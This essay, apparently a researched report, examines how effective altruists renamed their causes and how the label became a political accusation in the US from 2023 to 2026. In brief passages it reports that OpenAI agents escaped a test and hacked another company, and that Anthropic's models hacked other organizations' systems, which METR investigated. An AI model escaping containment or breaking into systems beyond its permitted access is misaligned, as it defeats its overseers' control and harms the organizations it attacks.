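The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thezvi reported that it reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in Britain's. A year later, in a retrospective with the same main title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who had praised the book, and said that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress. Soares also discussed it with The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*. It is hard to imagine a book about longtermism attracting the same people.

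Reviewers disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that the physicist Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus put the truth somewhere in between. Some of the harshest criticism came from sympathetic outlets. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, and Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Adam Becker, who had already written a book attacking longtermists, argued in *The Atlantic* that the authors were wrong but earnest, and "not grifters". His review gives some support to MIRI's hope that bluntness would earn it a reputation for sincerity, even among people it couldn't persuade.

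The book's effect on policy is much harder to judge. MIRI (2025) told supporters that the book was causing wide public discussion and that MIRI's chief executive had testified to the Canadian House of Commons, but MIRI was trying to raise $6 million at the time. In 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But by then AI agents had escaped from OpenAI and hacked another company, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was warning that Congress had perhaps a year to act. Either could have prompted her call without the book.

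In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander noticed that moderates and MIRI both refuse to adjust their message for the sake of public relations, yet each believes its own message is better public relations. Moderates think caution keeps them on speaking terms with companies, universities and governments. Alexander also regretted that the book under review made its section on military strikes so prominent, because hostile critics would exaggerate it.

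Candor does not require everyone to sound like MIRI. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, so he would mislead people by telling them that everyone will die. MIRI's first reason is that nearly everyone else is diplomatic, which leaves a gap. If so, a few blunt organizations can fill it while the rest keep using milder words.

### Defending the name of effective altruism

After FTX, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided to keep its name. In *Stewardship*, its March 2025 strategy, it also ruled out winding down, breaking up or becoming an AI organization. It would take a "principles-first" approach, promoting a way of deciding how to do good rather than any one cause. Those principles include impartiality and the idea that saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten.

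CEA thought that effective altruists had spent two years in a "defensive crouch" and had let their critics define them. It wanted to repair the brand partly so that effective altruists could work elsewhere without hiding their ideas or associations. Surveys showed that few people knew much about effective altruism, and CEA took this as good news because barely formed opinions are easier to change. But the same finding could support choosing another name, since an organization gives up little by dropping one that hardly anyone knows.

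When CEA first announced the approach, one member argued that it should change its name if it would not serve its members as customers. Another replied that CEA was the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists.

Alexander had already defended the movement in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired and then rehired Sam Altman. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and moving 400 million chickens out of cages. Alexander estimated that its charities were saving about 50,000 lives a year. He compared this to ending all American deaths from guns, AIDS and melanoma and preventing an attack on the scale of September 11, which together would save about 44,000. He called the alliance with Bankman-Fried bad, but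 was not sure that the movement's scandals canceled out even one life saved.

His comparison is a good answer to people who say the movement has achieved nothing, but weaker evidence that it has done more good than harm. The forecaster Eli Lifland made this objection under a repost of Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), pointing out that most leading effective altruists probably consider longtermist causes the most important. Whether the movement has done more good than harm would then depend mainly on its record on AI, which is open to dispute. Alexander listed the training method behind ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic as achievements. Gebru and Torres would count both as harms, and so might someone at MIRI.

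The critic Freddie deBoer objected to the name for a different reason. SSC Podcast (2023) quotes him calling effective altruism "a shell game" because its definition describes what every sincere charitable person already tries to do. If he is right, the label adds only membership in a group. But plenty of generous people never compare what two charities achieve per dollar, and would find doing so cold. They can at least tell from the name what sort of argument to expect.

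MacAskill also wants to keep the movement, but he disagrees with managing its brand. In his October 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he wrote that a "PR mentality" had taken hold after FTX, had failed by its own standards and was "corrosive to EA's soul". He thinks effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so further controversy does them little harm and they may as well say what they believe. He urged experienced members to acknowledge their affiliation publicly. He thought Zabel's advice to talk less about effective altruism may have been right in 2022, but that people had since taken it too far.

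Yet MacAskill, who helped coin "longtermism", says little in defense of the word. He thinks AI will change the world so quickly that ordinary concern for future generations is enough to justify most of what he proposes. In his essay he argues for keeping "effective altruism", but his view of "longtermism" is close to Alexander's 2022 position.

*Variously Effective Altruism*, a reply to MacAskill, objects that the brand is already toxic, and blames the movement's conduct more than its unpopular ideas. It complains that effective altruists call people bad for not supporting the movement's causes, and were preoccupied with public relations long before FTX. If that is right, franker essays won't repair the name unless the behavior changes too. MacAskill's claim that controversy is unavoidable applies better to the movement than to a small policy group, which can avoid some of it by leaving the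 label off its website.

### Keeping the name but losing the habit

Some effective altruists fear for the movement's soul even though many of its organizations are thriving. They have watched local groups take neutral names, keep the same causes, and gradually stop discussing how to choose between them. One member described a renamed group's retreat for about 25 people, in an account with admittedly fictionalized details. Three or four of the guests were vegetarian, where the writer would once have expected about 70%. Most of the guests reacted to a talk on earning to give as if they had never heard of the idea.

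Someone who has never weighed AI against malaria or factory farming is unlikely to notice if AI work stops being the best use of her time. The term "AI safety" can also mean anything from preventing extinction to stopping petty scams. The writer had met graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

An organization could lose its purpose gradually. It takes up milder topics to gain credibility, intending to use its influence later to reduce the risk of extinction. It hires capable people who care about the milder topics, and some of the original staff leave. By the time it has the influence, its staff may no longer want to use it that way, or they may still want to but keep waiting until they have more.

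Defenders of the new names reply that they are more honest. Many groups had long judged their success by how many members moved into AI careers, so calling themselves AI safety groups tells students what the organizers want. This defense repeats the "bait and switch" complaint that some members made in 2022, and it uses Barnes's argument to support the opposite conclusion. The writer answered that organizers had supposedly wanted people to do the most good, which for some students might have meant working on farm animals.

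So far the evidence for this kind of drift is anecdotal, and a fictionalized retreat can't show how common it is. It would be more informative to ask members of renamed and unrenamed groups how they chose their cause and what would change their minds. MacAskill would like universities to have both an effective altruism group and an AI safety group, with some shared events. He concedes that students are now so interested in AI safety that a university with only an effective altruism group could miss many of them.

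## The charge that the new names are a rebrand

Effective altruists who regret the new names mostly worry about what their recruits will forget, but critics outside the movement suspect it of trying to mislead the public. These critics think effective altruists changed the words because people had come to dislike the old ones, while the beliefs, money and people stayed the same.

The suspicion predates the renamings. Émile Torres, who later helped coin "TESCREAL", accused the movement of brand management two months before FTX failed, when "longtermism" was still the attractive new name.

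### Torres on the selling of longtermism

In *Selling “longtermism”* (Salon, September 2022), Torres argued that the word was marketing. "Longtermism" sounds like long-term thinking, which most people want more of. Torres described the philosophy as being about fulfilling humanity's supposed potential across the cosmos, and argued that "potentialism" would have been a better name, though less catchy. Torres also noted that early members chose the name "effective altruism" by vote in 2011. They rejected "Effective Utilitarian Community", from which outsiders would have learned more about the philosophy.

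Torres's best evidence is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill discussed how to define "longtermism". He considered a strong definition, under which people should care most about long-run outcomes, and a weak one, under which they should be particularly concerned about them. He had more sympathy for the strong view and thought it was probably right, but he settled on the weak definition because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public", and because longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public accepted it.

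So MacAskill did choose the definition with an audience in mind. Whether that was deceptive depends on what he hid. A vegan who thinks all animal farming is wrong can campaign for people to eat less meat without misleading anyone, as long as she also believes the weaker claim and is open about the stronger one. MacAskill explained his choice on a public website, and two years later he and Greaves published a paper defending the strong view.

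The treatment of digital people is harder to excuse. In that paper, Greaves and MacAskill suggested that some $10^{45}$ of them could live in simulations in the Milky Way, and the case for longtermism gets stronger as the possible population grows. MacAskill's popular book mentions digital minds mainly as possible replacements for human workers. When a Reddit user asked about this, he answered that he had really wanted to discuss the subject but had run out of space, and he linked to a paper on it that Bostrom had co-written. Torres guessed that the real reason was fear of sounding too strange, which nobody can check. Whatever his reason, a reader moved by the thought of her great-grandchildren might have reacted differently to an argument about simulated people.

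Torres's other guesses about motives are less well supported. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and Torres suggested that Ord chose the odds of Russian roulette because they were memorable, and alarming enough to attract money without seeming hopeless. Torres gives no evidence that Ord reasoned this way.

### Weiss-Blatt's "bait-and-switch"

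In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accused effective altruists of advertising help for the world's poor while their leaders cared most about existential risk from AI. This is a different charge from giving old work a new name. She relied partly on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing" movement concerned with poverty from a "core" concerned with AI.

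Her evidence is mostly old forum posts, some of them embarrassing. In 2011 an influential member approved of how the group that became 80,000 Hours talked about "lives saved" in public while telling "hardcore members" about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it eventually drew more people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said of his own fundraising group, which prioritized the long-term future, that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities."

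These posts show that some influential people deliberately emphasized poverty when presenting the movement to the public. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members, but the posts don't establish that. Several of the people she quotes were objecting to the practice. Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer program on rationality, complained in 2018 that the movement's communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". A 2019 guide for members advised them to mention a wide range of causes, so that newcomers would not feel tricked. MacAskill observed in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animals and that the arguments about existential risk often convince them later, but he could simply have been describing people who changed their minds.

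Donations to the Against Malaria Foundation also bought bed nets, as donors intended. Recruits have a better complaint, because the movement wanted them to devote their careers to its causes. Sam Hilton, who organized effective altruist groups, wrote in 2020 that his adviser at 80,000 Hours had seemed to have "a hidden agenda to push me to work on AI".

Weiss-Blatt's essay doesn't mention Open Philanthropy's change from "longtermism" to "catastrophic risk", and some of the later changes made the language more direct, as her complaint would favor. "Navigating Transformative AI" describes what the money is for, and 80,000 Hours now says openly that it concentrates on AI. Alexander recommended keeping quiet in 2015, but in 2022 he argued for telling people directly that AI might kill them. Still, her examples give outsiders reason to be suspicious. If some of the movement's leading members once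 chose their public language to steer recruits, outsiders can reasonably ask for evidence when the language changes again.

### "But the ideas endure"

William Thibeau, who directs a program on the military at the conservative Claremont Institute, made the simplest version of the accusation in a July 2026 essay for Compact. He wrote that scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's, had led many effective altruists to renounce the name, and added, "But the ideas endure." As evidence, he cited the $1.25 billion that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out in 2025. He expected far more from Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He wanted Congress to make these networks of grantmakers disclose what they fund.

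Thibeau is right that the ideas endure, and few effective altruists would deny it. But keeping the same ideas under a new name isn't enough to show deception. People can drop a label and keep their beliefs without deceiving anyone, as they do when they leave a political party but keep voting for it.

### Three tests for an evasive name

A new name is evasive if it meets three conditions:

1. The work is unchanged.
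2. The reason given is not the real one.
3. The name misleads its audience about something they care about.

Suppose a restaurant poisons some of its customers and reopens a month later under a new name. If new owners have replaced the kitchen and the cooks, the new name is accurate. If the old owners admit that they changed it because of the poisoning, diners can decide whether to risk a meal. But if the cooks and kitchen are the same, the owners say they wanted a fresher image, and people come in who would have stayed away, the owners have deceived them about something that matters.

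The third condition is easy to overlook. Organizations often give bland reasons for changing a name, and this usually does no harm because nobody would have acted differently if they had known the real reason.

### Open Philanthropy and "catastrophic risk"

Open Philanthropy's 2023 change from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks" mostly meets the first condition. Its staff began to describe a different question for judging grants but kept funding nearly the same causes.

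The second condition is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's main reason was that these risks could kill many people soon, and its researchers had been considering that possibility for years. Joe Carlsmith joined full-time in early 2019 to study such questions. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) quotes an early summary of the hypotheses his team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Open Philanthropy therefore did not invent its official reason after FTX. But if the staff already took "AI soon" seriously in 2019, the timing of the change is even harder to explain, and the scandal may well have led Open Philanthropy to make it. In that case Open Philanthropy spun the change, without lying, by giving a true reason and leaving out a less flattering one.

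The charge is weak on the third condition. Open Philanthropy disclosed the old name, and anyone could read how the staff judged grants. A congressional aide who saw only the new name might not realize that some of the staff gave great weight to people who do not exist yet. She would have little reason to care if the grant paid for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, but more if it paid for a purely longtermist project, such as refuges for a few survivors.

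The team that recruits people to these causes is a more doubtful case, because Open Philanthropy removed "effective altruism" from its name without giving a reason on the team's page. A student who takes a fellowship from a "capacity building" program might want to know whether the funder hopes she will join the movement, and she can find out from the fund's current list of opportunities. This assessment could change if, for example, internal messages from 2023 showed that staff chose the new names to escape the association with FTX and agreed to give the public a different reason.

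### Anthropic's founders and effective altruism

In Anthropic's case, the dispute is about how its leaders describe themselves, since the company never had "effective altruism" in its name. When WIRED asked Daniela Amodei, the company's president, about effective altruism in 2025, she answered, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that she had the impression it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

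WIRED disputed these answers in the same passage, noting that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and had recently joined Anthropic, and that Askell had once been married to MacAskill. Effective altruists were also annoyed, and one accused Anthropic of a lack of candor in a long forum post listing the company's ties to the movement. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the quotes, taken in isolation, gave a "pretty misleading picture", but sympathized with anyone who has to answer a journalist looking for damaging lines.

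Amodei answered more carefully in a later interview, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology but has no "political affiliation". Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, "says he is not part of it", according to *Effective Altruism*, an October 2026 AFP report in The Standard.

Reporters have documented many ties. Fortune (2025) covered Karnofsky's hiring, which Anthropic had not announced. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, lists several others and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on employees and investors who have promised a tenth of their income to charity. Some of these ties say much more about the present than others:

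| Tie | When | How much it bears on the denials |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as its 43rd signatory | About 2010 | Little on its own; he was a graduate student, though the register still lists him |
| Dario Amodei and Karnofsky were roommates | Before Anthropic | Little; it shows friendship |
| Co-founder Ben Mann wrote "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" | 2019 | Some, but only for Mann, two years before the company existed |
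| Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff | January 2025 | A good deal; he helps to write its safety strategy |
| The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2025 | A good deal; the trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company |
| Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference, three of them recruiters | Early 2026 | A good deal; it suggests that Anthropic still looks for staff there |
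| All seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth | Dario Amodei repeated it in January 2026 | Uncertain; it depends on where they give |

The relationship had clearly not ended in 2025, so the statements meet the first condition if "the work" means the company's dealings with the movement. They probably meet the second too, at least in Daniela Amodei's case. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was then trying to repair the brand, was a trustee of Anthropic, so "outdated" is an odd description. One commenter on the forum quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which called them "both excited about effective altruism", though other commenters thought this was unfair. The page makes her claim to know little about the subject hard to accept, although it doesn't show what she believed more than seven years later.

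Anthropic had an obvious reason to want some distance. Bankman-Fried had been one of its early investors, and Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 allies of President Trump were attacking Dario Amodei over AI "doomerism". It is still an inference that this explains what Amodei's sister told WIRED.

The ties matter to outsiders mostly because of the money. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, Transformer estimated that the co-founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its entire history. Anthropic went public that November and was soon worth about $1 trillion. If the founders' shares of the company had stayed the same, the pledges would by then have been worth

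$$37.8 \times \frac{1000}{380} \approx 99 \text{ billion dollars}$$

If a nonprofit from this world praises a bill that Anthropic also supports, a legislator would want to know that the nonprofit may hope for some of the money that Anthropic's founders have pledged. Dario Amodei has stated the 80% pledge publicly, in an essay that NDTV covered. But to judge the conflict of interest, the legislator also needs to know how close the founders are to the charities that may benefit.

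WIRED's readers probably weren't misled, because the article gave the ties right next to the quotes. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz 2026), Alex Shultz, a critic of the movement, wrote that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are effective altruists and others are "hiding in plain sight". That phrase is fair, because any attempt at concealment has worked badly.

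Daniela Amodei's first answer comes closest to evasion in either case, but her later one is reasonable. Dario Amodei's denial is easier to defend, since agreeing with a movement and giving to its charities don't make someone a member. A defender on the forum pointed out that another early signatory of the pledge he signed no longer supports the movement at all. Neither Daniela nor Dario appears to have publicly adopted the label.

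Anthropic still uses the vocabulary of AI risk. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's stock market prospectus, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism, but in this legal document they repeat the claim that critics most associate with it.

### How well the replies hold up

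People accused of rebranding often answer that they changed a name because their work had changed. That is true of Coefficient Giving, which started working with many donors, and partly true of Giving What We Can, which changed its recommendations. It does little to explain Open Philanthropy's 2023 changes.

Another reply is that people leave movements, and an old pledge shouldn't tie them to one forever. There is good evidence that Anthropic has split from many of its former allies. According to Nolan, most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees, and some prominent safety researchers regarded it as a threat. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day its shares began trading,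 more than 100 people, including a former Anthropic researcher, protested outside its headquarters. This split is too bitter to be a public relations exercise. But it began in the run-up to the share sale, so it can't explain what Daniela Amodei said in 2025. It is also a disagreement about how fast to build AI, and people on both sides may be effective altruists.

A third answer is that most people who work on AI risk never joined the movement. Pledge figures seem to support this at Anthropic. The *Journal* found at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives who had signed the 10% pledge. Even if all of them still worked there, they would be about 1% of the staff. The true share of effective altruists is probably higher, because many never sign the pledge. The signatories also include Dario Amodei, his chief of staff and two other co-founders, so the answer is much more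 convincing for ordinary engineers than for the people in charge. It is less certain for the field as a whole, given how many people Zabel thought had come through effective altruism.

The best-supported reply is that critics would object under any name because they disagree with the ideas themselves. Thibeau's essay begins by claiming that a daughter's smile is naturally dearer than a stranger's, and he rejects the impartial concern for strangers on which effective altruism rests. Spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026) compares spending on AI risk unfavorably with cancer research, on the grounds that cancer is real and superintelligence is "entirely hypothetical".

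METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a useful example because its name contains none of the disputed words. When Anthropic asked it to investigate four incidents in which the company's models had hacked into other organizations' systems, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (The Blaze, 2026) attacked METR for its connections to effective altruism. These included its chief executive's ties to the movement in college and its origins in a research center run by a former housemate of Dario Amodei. The connection to Amodei's former housemate raises a fair question about METR's independence, but that question doesn't depend on anyone's ties to effective altruism.

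This reply gives good reason to doubt that a new name will win over such critics. But even critics who would never be satisfied may still be right that a particular name is an evasion.

### How critics reacted to the new language

Thibeau presents the retreat from the label as a response to scandal, and treats the continuing grants as proof that little else has changed. Shultz is similarly unimpressed when people at Anthropic don't call themselves effective altruists.

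Gebru distrusted the term "AI safety" as well as "longtermism". The title of her 2022 essay put "AI safety" in quotation marks and called it a dangerous brand, so switching from one term to the other would have been unlikely to placate her.

Torres objects to the wider ideology, not only to its vocabulary, and the criticism shows no sign of ending. An advocate who speaks only of extinction and wants to halt AI would seem to meet much of it, since Torres objected more to "existential risk" than to "extinction" and supported a moratorium on AI research. But in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres 2026), published a few days after the November midterm elections, Torres described founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped that progressives newly elected to Congress would listen to it.

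## "Effective altruist" as an accusation in US politics, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the Pentagon posted a slogan against effective altruism on social media. Three years earlier, the movement's critics in Washington had mostly been academics and Democrats, who thought its money was drawing Congress's attention away from harm AI was already doing.

### Politico and the congressional fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon (2023) found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, by his account, Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead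 on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people on loan to the government, and other groups fund fellows too. But ethics experts worried about Open Philanthropy's interests because it had funded OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and some of the fellows seemed to be helping write laws that would govern both companies. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

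Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates did not need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its original grant from Open Philanthropy.

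Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the expert advice Congress was hearing. It had given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by 2021, and it gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, told contacts at another policy network that he had shown about 40 congressional staffers a plan for licensing advanced AI. He asked the contacts to keep the plan and his name "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final, and said that no funder could influence its conclusions.

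Politico's next long article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, was about the newcomers' culture. One biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration", and others described group houses, polyamory and a cult. In an example of stigma by association, Nancy Connell of Rutgers University said that effective altruists tended to go by three initials, like SBF.

Connell also made a more serious claim, that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe problems as "catastrophic" to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began before its first Open Philanthropy grant. If Connell was right, some people in Washington already took the word "catastrophic" as a sign of who was funding the work, at about the time funders were adopting it as a milder alternative to "existential".

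The term "AI safety" had the same problem. Effective altruists had taken it over, and at least one critic of their influence gave it up to distance himself from them. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he now preferred to call his field "systems safety" because "AI safety" was "a tainted word now".

Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, defended the newcomers' sincerity and said that Washington could deal with present and existential harms together. Both sides agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology, and few other donors had offered to pay for them. A week after Bordelon's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups that had appeared in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

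The accusation was not yet partisan. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, worried that people from this world were not diverse and paid too little attention to the AI that already screens résumés. But when the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation summarized Bordelon's findings, it began by calling the funder "left-wing", whereas Bordelon had written about Silicon Valley billionaires.

### Jacobin on the chip bans

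In February 2024, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blamed the movement for a hawkish foreign policy. It claimed that CSET had carefully directed President Biden's October 2022 ban on exporting advanced chips to China. Its evidence was mostly that senior White House officials had worked at CSET and had argued for using export controls to slow China's progress on AI. This shows that people from CSET were well placed to shape the policy, but it is weaker evidence that CSET's funder shaped it, because Biden's staff may have hired these officials for views they already held.

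The Trump administration now makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the movement would let China win. Someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI could provoke both complaints, because they may want to restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy and the systems that American companies can build.

### "Doomers" and the sale of chips

In the autumn of 2025 Congress considered making chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American companies before selling them to Chinese ones. Nvidia, which could make as much as $50 billion selling AI chips to China over the following year, told Washington that the idea came from "AI doomers" and left-wing paranoia. Republicans who supported the rule were shocked. Its Senate sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, had promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment".

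Banks had no evident connection to effective altruism that he could disavow. Congress left the rule out of the defense bill it passed that December. But Nvidia had also made commercial arguments and used ordinary lobbyists, so nobody can tell how much the name-calling contributed.

That November David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who had accused effective altruists of a "bait-and-switch". She had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

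Weiss-Blatt's total is evidence that a few people paid for most of this work. Sacks argued that the money also explained public opinion. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money". But China and the United States differ in many ways unrelated to Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. A campaign to frighten people about extinction would be unlikely to produce those worries.

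### Hegseth's statement on Anthropic

By late February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were in open conflict. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, thezvi wrote in *AI #157* that the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme steps against the company.

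Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called its terms of service "defective altruism". He said that no contractor or supplier to the military could do business with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon would stop using its models within six months. Trump had already told the whole federal government to stop using them. Hegseth's full statement is in *Department of War*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum.

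Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces operate. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism would agree with him. Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. This principle gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy its software from another company, but it doesn't obviously justify forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic.

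Neither side's position depended on effective altruism. A civil libertarian with no interest in the distant future could have refused the same terms, and one forum member noted that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because the technology was not yet reliable. Hegseth used the effective altruist label to attribute the refusal to ideology. In March Anthropic went to court and, according to thezvi's *AI #159*, argued that the government was retaliating against it for protected speech.

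### Humans First

Humans First began as an attempt to unite left and right against the power of AI companies. At a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, an associate of Bannon's represented Trump's supporters, and one of the organizers had become known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched itself as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021.

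The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused effective altruists of packaging a regulatory program for the right. "You cannot change the ideology of an authentic movement," he wrote, "but you can change the wrapper on a product." Sacks shared Schachtel's article and called the group a "censorship power play".

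Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that the group had never taken his money. "I don't know who he is," she said. She explained the relaunch by saying that the left and right work differently and use different vocabularies.

The relaunch gave the group a new leader and a new audience as well as new branding. Kremer talked about chatbots that manipulate children or help people take their own lives. Still, a conservative thinking of joining might reasonably want to know where the group came from. The new public face also drew criticism from Schachtel, who treated it as proof of deception.

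The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, made the same charge against the whole movement, saying the movement hired a few Republican lobbyists as "cover" while its donors and staff remained overwhelmingly Democratic. The group put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, several times Weiss-Blatt's figure, but this total includes money for left-of-center political causes as well as AI.

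### The September campaign

*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, an October 2026 column by the philosopher Peter Singer, describes the events that set off the largest attack. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that researchers there thought AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of other AI companies supported him.

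Trump called fears about AI a hoax and likened them to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump saluting, with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" over it. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). These posts were part of a wider effort to promote AI with memes, in which the administration cast effective altruists "as the enemy", according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

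The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. A section on "The Anthropic knot" named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. Nearly four years after the fraud, the memo mentioned Bankman-Fried but was mostly about beliefs that many conservatives would dislike, such as veganism and civil rights for digital minds.

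Some of that material is accurate. Many effective altruists count a foreigner's life as equal to a neighbor's, and some worry about the welfare of shrimp. A voter can reject those views without misunderstanding the movement, but it is less fair to assume that everyone who fears advanced AI shares them. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo did not tie these ideas directly to Amodei.

Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. The joke doesn't answer the administration's main argument, that the movement's approach to AI safety would let China overtake the United States.

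Attacks continued through the autumn, and not only from the right. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that conservative papers had called the movement a "wacky cult" and "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

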